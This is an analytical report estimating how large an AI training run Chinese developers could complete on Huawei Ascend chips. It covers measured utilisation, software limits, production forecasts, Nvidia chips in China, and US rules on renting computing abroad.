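Huawei says it can connect up to 512,000 of these chips through two layers of switches, and up to a million with a further change to the network. These are design limits. At CXMT's current yields, Chinese memory would be enough for about 560,000 Ascend 960DTs in 2028, so a 512,000-chip cluster would take nearly all of that year's output.

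### Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE

The most detailed account of a large training run on Ascend chips is *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team. The model has 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. The team trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips, apparently 910Bs, and reported 30.0 per cent utilisation, up from 18.9 per cent in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips.

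The team also measured how much each group of changes contributed. It reported the results as cumulative percentage gains, from which the utilisation after each step can be calculated.

| Change | Utilisation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recalculate only selected results and move others to the host computer's memory | 21.9% |
| Run communication at the same time as computing | 24.3% |
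| Remove delays in the host computer, which hands work to the chips | 28.2% |
| Merge small operations into larger ones | 30.0% |

These changes, all in software, together increased the useful output of each chip by more than half. The team also designed the model around the chip. It simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one with wide layers, because Ascends have a lot of arithmetic speed compared with their memory and network bandwidth. It made the model's dimensions multiples of 256 because Ascend matrix units multiply 16-by-16 blocks of numbers. In Huawei's own tests, the finished model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, the best-known Chinese model at the time.

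The 30 per cent depends on what the team counted. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At the reported 1.46 million tokens per second, that gives

1.46 million × 6 × 39 billion ÷ 6,000 chips = 57 TFLOPS per chip

A 910B is rated at 313 to 400 TFLOPS, so utilisation by this method would be only 14 to 18 per cent. The team probably also counted attention operations, which compare each token with others in the text and increase in number as the text gets longer. *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves these out and reports 21 per cent utilisation for Nvidia's B300.

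These comparisons suggest that Ascend runs reach a slightly smaller share of rated speed than similar Nvidia runs. The 910C should be easier to keep busy than the B300, because it has a little more memory and network bandwidth per unit of 16-bit speed. The larger difference is in the speed of the chips themselves. In these runs a B300 did about 470 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic and a 910C about 135, although the models and counting methods differ.

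### Other models trained on Ascend

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, has trained several large models on Ascends. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper with Huawei, describes models with 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, the largest of which was trained on 8,192 devices. The paper claims high utilisation but does not give a figure. *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) reported that the company had pretrained a newer model on 8,192 910Cs. That model has 17 billion active parameters, less than half as many as Pangu Ultra MoE.

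*China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) calls a preview version in this series the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese technology. That is hard to reconcile with China Telecom's 1.1-trillion-parameter TeleChat3 model, since Liu and colleagues say they released the TeleChat3 models openly.

The 8,192 chips in these runs are a little over 1 per cent of the 610,000 910Cs that Huawei is thought to have made in late 2024 and 2025. Their combined 16-bit performance rating equals that of about 6,600 H100s, while Epoch AI says frontier training takes tens of thousands of AI chips. Published Ascend runs are therefore much smaller than Huawei's output would allow.

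Other developers have trained smaller or more specialised models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend servers (ZDNet Korea, *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다*). *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that its developers trained, tested and served on Ascends. In June 2026, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* listed five models trained on Chinese chips and reported that more Chinese labs were trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training.

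Pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, needs many chips working together for weeks or months. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained model, usually with much less data. Inference is the easiest to spread over many chips, because separate groups of chips can answer separate users.

Claims about Ascend training often concern post-training. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) appears to be the technical paper on this work. The post-training adjusted all the model's parameters, which is demanding for a cluster of this size, but it does not show that Ascends could have pretrained the model. Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for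 China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training.

### DeepSeek's R2

The best-known failure on Ascend is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to R1. Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025, three people told the Financial Times. Persistent technical problems kept DeepSeek from completing a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), also relaying the Financial Times).

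The sources were anonymous, and the coverage of R2 traces back to one newspaper report, so the number of articles adds little evidence. The published accounts do not identify the exact fault. SiliconANGLE (2025) cited analysts who blamed unstable chips and slow links between them. It also cited Ritwik Gupta of the University of California at Berkeley, who said Huawei's software was thought to be inferior to Nvidia's.

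Huawei had published its results for Pangu Ultra MoE only three months earlier. Both accounts can be true, because the Pangu team had inside knowledge of the hardware and designed its model to fit, while DeepSeek had built its methods and code around Nvidia chips. A company that needs to release a model quickly may lose more from the months spent adapting to new hardware than it spends on the chips.

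### CANN and the scarcity argument

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, includes a compiler, a library of ready-made operations and the software that moves data between chips. Huawei first released it in 2018, and Epoch AI describes it as years behind CUDA.

Training on Ascends is difficult partly because some software components are missing or unsuitable. The Intern Lumina developers had to rebuild the part of their model that runs the experts because the original relied on code written for GPUs. They also replaced an attention library that does not exist for Ascends. As a result, a model can train incorrectly without any obvious error. Before one large run, Liu and colleagues found that the same model behaved differently on different hardware. They traced this to an inconsistency in weight decay, a routine step that keeps parameters from growing too large.

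Other problems appear only at scale. Ascend firmware lowers a chip's clock speed to save power when operations are very short. MoE models contain many short operations, so the chips slowed down during training. When Liu and colleagues changed the setting, throughput on 4,096 devices rose by 25 to 30 per cent. Keeping other programs off the host processors added another 10 to 15 per cent in large configurations.

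Even ordinary code written in PyTorch, the most common training software, can run poorly on Ascend chips. On 16 Ascend dies, Sun and colleagues cut the time per training step from 3.72 to 2.61 seconds by replacing PyTorch's standard method of dividing a model among chips. The standard method was probably slower partly because most of its data transfers were not multiples of 512 bytes, and these ran at half the bandwidth of the others.

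Inference has similar difficulties. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports a field study of two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards. Both models gave correct answers only after the researchers wrote twelve patches, switched off several performance features and added tools to deal with recurring faults. The researchers considered the hardware capable and the engineering effort the main obstacle.

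Epoch AI thinks a shortage of Nvidia chips could improve CANN. Much of CUDA's quality comes from leading AI companies that push Nvidia's chips to their limits and report the faults they find. If export controls force Chinese labs to use Ascends, their work would expose CANN's faults in the same way. Chinese labs may also share more with Huawei than Western labs share with their suppliers, because many publish their models and want a strong domestic industry.

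The gains in the Pangu and TeleChat3 papers support this argument, since large improvements came from fixing specific faults that other developers can avoid. But Huawei's own engineers worked on both, so the papers are weak evidence of what an outside lab could do alone. A shortage of chips can also slow the process, because it limits how many tests a lab can run. Liu and colleagues write that engineers used to test each promising setup for an hour on thousands of chips, and took about seven days to tune one model. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, which keeps some of the most demanding work off Huawei's chips.

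### How much of the rated speed a run can use

The reported figures need adjusting before they can be used in one calculation. Sun and colleagues rate a 910C at about 706 TFLOPS, or 353 for each of its two dies, instead of the usual 800, probably because they count only its matrix units. The last column of the table gives their results recalculated at 800 TFLOPS. It also gives the Pangu results, recalculated with six operations per active parameter and the 910B's range of ratings.

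| Run | Chips | Utilisation as reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before tuning | about 4,000 | 18.9% | 9–11% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | about 6,000 | 30.0% | 14–18% |
| Sun and colleagues, 505-billion-parameter MoE | 384 | 19.1% | 17% |
| Sun and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, standard software | 64 | 35.7% | 31% |
| Sun and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, new software | 64 | 48.0% | 42% |

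The two highest figures come from a small model that doesn't use a mixture of experts (MoE), trained on 64 chips, so they are a poor guide to a run with thousands. For a large MoE model, the evidence supports a range of 15 to 30 per cent of the 16-bit rating, with a central estimate of about 20 per cent. The low end is the 17 per cent from the 505-billion-parameter run, reduced by the one-seventh lost to restarts on Nvidia chips. The high end is Huawei's best reported result, and assumes that better software makes up for restarts.

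All of these runs used 910-series chips, which can't train in FP8. Moving to FP8 on a 950DT doubles the chip's rated speed but doesn't reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other. In the 505-billion-parameter run, computing took 65 per cent of each step. Halving only the computing time would shorten the step by about a third, so the chips would work about 1.5 times as fast while their rated speed doubled. Utilisation would therefore fall by about a quarter, from a range of 15 to 30 per cent to 11 to 22 per cent of the FP8 rating, with a central estimate of 15 per cent.

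At these central values, a 910C would deliver about 160 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic. The 32-core 950DT would deliver about 140 TFLOPS in FP8, or more if its faster network and memory reduce the time it spends waiting for data.

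## The largest training run that Chinese-made chips allow

To estimate the largest run that Ascend chips could complete, we have to assume a length, a utilisation and a number format. Suppose a developer trains for 90 days in FP8 at 35 per cent of rated speed. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at their announced 1 PFLOPS would perform

160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million = 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

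DeepSeek reportedly plans to install that many 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but to run models rather than train them. Huawei's announced Atlas 950 SuperCluster, with about 524,000 of these chips, would reach 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the same assumptions.

### How the assumptions change the result

A utilisation of 35 per cent is optimistic for Ascends. Measurements of large mixture-of-experts models on these chips, converted to FP8, suggest 11 to 22 per cent. Analysts expect something closer to 35 per cent from Nvidia chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs for three months. If those are H100s working in FP8, they would be running at 32 per cent of their rated speed. Josh You thinks the run would probably need more GPUs, which would make the utilisation lower.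 An Ascend cluster might reach 35 per cent if it ran as well as a good H100 cluster, but 15 per cent is a better guess for the next year or two.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 160,000 950DTs (FLOP) | 524,000 950DTs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 35%, 1 PFLOPS | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 32-core chips, 919 TFLOPS | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 28-core chips, 804 TFLOPS | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
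| FP16 instead of FP8, 547 TFLOPS | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 22% utilisation | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 15% utilisation | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 11% utilisation | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 180 days | 8.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |

Utilisation matters most, because it is the least certain input and the result is proportional to it. The chip version matters much less. The two effects multiply, so 160,000 of the 32-core chips at 15 per cent utilisation would reach only 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 40 per cent of the figure in the first row.

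Training in FP16 instead of FP8 would nearly halve the number of operations if utilisation stayed the same. But Ascends are more likely to reach 20 per cent utilisation in FP16, at which the 160,000 chips would perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A run in FP8 at 15 per cent utilisation would be about 40 per cent larger.

A developer can also train for longer. At 15 per cent utilisation, a run would need 210 days to match a 90-day run at 35 per cent. Ninety days is about normal for a leading model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the training of OpenAI's newest flagship model at 90 to 120 days.

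### Comparison with GPT-6 Astra

That flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026 and has one of the largest public estimates of training compute. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article from October 2026, puts it at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. It gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Both figures are outside estimates, because the large AI companies don't publish such details.

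The reported hardware is consistent with the estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*). A Blackwell B200 has a rated speed of about 5 PFLOPS in FP8. If OpenAI used 100,000 of them for 90 to 120 days, 10²⁷ FLOP implies 19 to 26 per cent utilisation. But whoever made the estimate may have started from the same chip count, in which case the agreement does little to confirm it. Part of the total may also come from post-training on other machines.

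With 160,000 950DTs at 35 per cent utilisation, a Chinese developer could complete a run a little under half the size of Astra's in 90 days. At 15 per cent, the run would be less than a fifth the size of Astra's but still about nine times the size of GPT-4's. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 370,000 of these chips at 35 per cent utilisation, or 860,000 at 15 per cent.

Known runs on Chinese chips are much smaller. China Telecom's pretraining run on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs would have used about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's total, if it lasted 90 days at 20 per cent of the chips' FP16 speed. The largest claimed run is by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips (Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*). The report doesn't name the chip or give the length of the run,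 but if the chips were as fast as 910Cs, 90 days at 20 per cent would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Huang expected OpenAI's next run to use 400,000 GPUs, according to Infobae, which reports no start date. Using four times as many chips for the same length of time would give nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Announced clusters and the chips to fill them

DeepSeek's plan became public in September 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) and others relayed a Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with the plan. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed it, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. The plan calls for at least 160,000 chips, which would fill only part of the computing capacity DeepSeek is planning in Inner Mongolia.

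Filling DeepSeek's order for 160,000 950DTs would take half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Bloomberg's sources put the year's output in the low hundreds of thousands and said DeepSeek might wait more than a year for the chips because Huawei has other customers. With a wait that long, a run that used all 160,000 could not start before late 2027, by which time Huawei expects to be selling the 960DT.

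DeepSeek doesn't currently plan to train on these chips, but it could change its mind, and the order is evidence of how many Ascends one Chinese developer can hope to buy. A training run on all the chips in the order would span about 20 SuperPoDs, and the slower links between SuperPoDs could lower utilisation. Huawei's technology will soon connect as many as 100,000 chips in one cluster, according to The Straits Times. A training run on 100,000 950DTs would reach 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation.

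Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, too few for the 524,000-chip SuperCluster. Even if one developer bought them all and ran them at 35 per cent utilisation, the training run would total 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Astra's.

A SuperCluster would be easier to fill in 2027. If CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects, Huawei could get enough Chinese memory for about 950,000 of the smaller 950DTs, and one SuperCluster would use 55 per cent of them. But Huawei plans to move to the 960DT, and every 960DT it makes leaves less memory for 950DTs.

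At CXMT's current yields, Chinese memory could support slightly more than 512,000 960DT chips in 2028. A cluster of 512,000 would reach 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation and 1.2 × 10²⁷ at 15 per cent, so it could exceed Astra's total even at the utilisation seen on Ascends so far.

### How many chips one run can get

The share of Huawei's production that one developer can gather limits the size of a training run more than Huawei's network designs do, because no developer will get a whole year's output. Huawei already divides its systems among more than 370 customers.

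About 43 per cent of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 are in 950PRs, which suit inference better than training. These chips can still help training indirectly, because a developer that processes users' prompts on 950PRs needs fewer 950DTs for inference and can use more of them for training.

A developer with plenty of suitable chips still can't use them all for one training run. When OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, which You told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, and one estimate put inference alone at 44 per cent of its computing. If DeepSeek kept the same share of its 160,000 chips for users and ran no experiments, it would have about 90,000 left for training. Those chips could support a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP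 at 35 per cent utilisation, or about 10²⁶ at 15 per cent.

More chips also don't always lead to a larger final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI used more of its computing for experiments and, under pressure from competitors, did not take the time to scale up the new training methods.

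The next table converts the estimates of Huawei's output with Chinese-made HBM into run sizes, based on 90 days of training in FP8. The 2026 figure and the higher 2028 figure come from Epoch AI. The 2027 range and the lower 2028 figure are based on CXMT's yield staying at about 25 per cent. The low end of the 2027 range applies if Huawei makes only 960DTs that year, and the high end if it makes only 950DTs with 96 GB.

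| Year | H100-equivalents made | A tenth in one run, 15% utilisation (FLOP) | A tenth in one run, 35% (FLOP) | All in one run, 35% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 120,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 320,000–480,000 | 0.7–1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.7–2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7–2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, current yields | 570,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, improved yields | 1,000,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |

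Because Huawei makes the chips over the whole year, a run that uses a share of the full 2028 output could not start until the end of 2028 and would finish in spring 2029.

A tenth is a large share by American standards. The 100,000 GPUs that trained Astra equal about 2 per cent of the 4.5 million that Nvidia sold in 2025. If the largest Chinese run got the same share of Huawei's 2028 output, it would reach only about 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent. But scarcity may push Chinese developers to concentrate their chips more, and Beijing could steer supplies to a favoured lab. DeepSeek's order, equal to half a year's output of 950DTs, suggests that a tenth is not too high.

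The table covers only one year's production, but developers can also train on chips from earlier years. By the end of 2028, Huawei would have made about 1.5 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM and roughly a million 910Cs with foreign HBM. A tenth of that stock would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP at 35 per cent, nearly twice the figure for 2028 production alone. But a single run could not efficiently combine 910Cs with newer chips, because the fast chips would have to wait for the slow ones. Some of the older chips will also have failed or be in use for inference.

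Chips from other Chinese makers, such as Cambricon and T-Head, would add little to any single run because they would be hard to combine with Ascends.

On these figures, a Chinese developer using only domestic chips and memory could probably complete a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027, and perhaps 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with chips made by the end of 2028. These runs would be several times larger than GPT-4's but smaller than Astra's. The developer could match Astra by using a much larger share of the chips or training for much longer.

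### Nvidia chips inside China

The limits above apply only to Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies can also train on Nvidia hardware. One H100 or H200 running in FP8 for 90 days at 35 per cent of peak throughput performs 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer with 100,000 of them could complete a run of 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same size of run that a tenth of Huawei's 2028 output in the table would allow.

Chinese companies already own many Nvidia chips. Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million to China in the first half of 2025 and 678,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported by Baptista and Pan. Some may be slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. If all 678,000 were as fast as the H100, a tenth of them could complete a training run of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

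Licensed sales add to this stock. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to China again. Each buyer needs a licence, and the US government takes a 25 per cent fee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. The article names the H100, while other accounts name the H200. Because buyers also need Beijing's approval, either government can reduce these sales.

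Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's most advanced chips were still reaching China in September 2026, in "modest quantities". Will DePue, a former researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). His claim rests on his own research. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad instead of smuggling them in.

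Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is about five times as fast as Huawei's 950DT. At 35 per cent utilisation, a developer could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days with about 73,000 B200s or 370,000 950DTs.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also train on chips they rent in data centres abroad, mostly in South-east Asia. The Institute for Progress estimates that this remote access could account for a quarter of China's total AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. At a third, rented chips would provide half as much computing as Chinese companies have at home.

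Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's data center rental market because they need computing power to compete with American companies in training. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had arranged to rent capacity from Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore.

Until November 2026, US rules controlled where the chips went but mostly not who used them remotely. That month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote use, which it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

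A data centre anywhere outside the United States now needs a licence to give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750. Running for 90 days at 35 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the total used to train GPT-4. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for experiments and small models but not for a leading model.

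Renting below the threshold from several data centres would not help much. The limit also applies to linked centres that share a workload, and to access through intermediaries (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Chips installed before the rule can fall under it if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the rule by having someone else do the training, because renting out computing to train models for Chinese companies requires a licence too, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

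*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems such as those that online shops use. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. A Chinese company that began a 90-day run on the day the rule took effect could therefore just finish it. Nvidia has already told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware, and banks have stopped lending for Aolani's project. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian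 Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* described Nvidia's suspension as temporary.

It is too early to know how much rented computing the rule will remove. Cloud companies say they have no guidance on how to apply for a licence, and the rule contains drafting errors. Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, presumably because chips that stay in the country are not exported.

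The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress could tighten the controls further. Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

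If the rule works, Chinese companies will need more domestic chips at a time when Huawei can't meet existing demand. At equal utilisation, a company would need five 950DTs to replace each B200 it can no longer rent. More buyers would compete for Ascends, making it harder for any one developer to gather enough for a large run.
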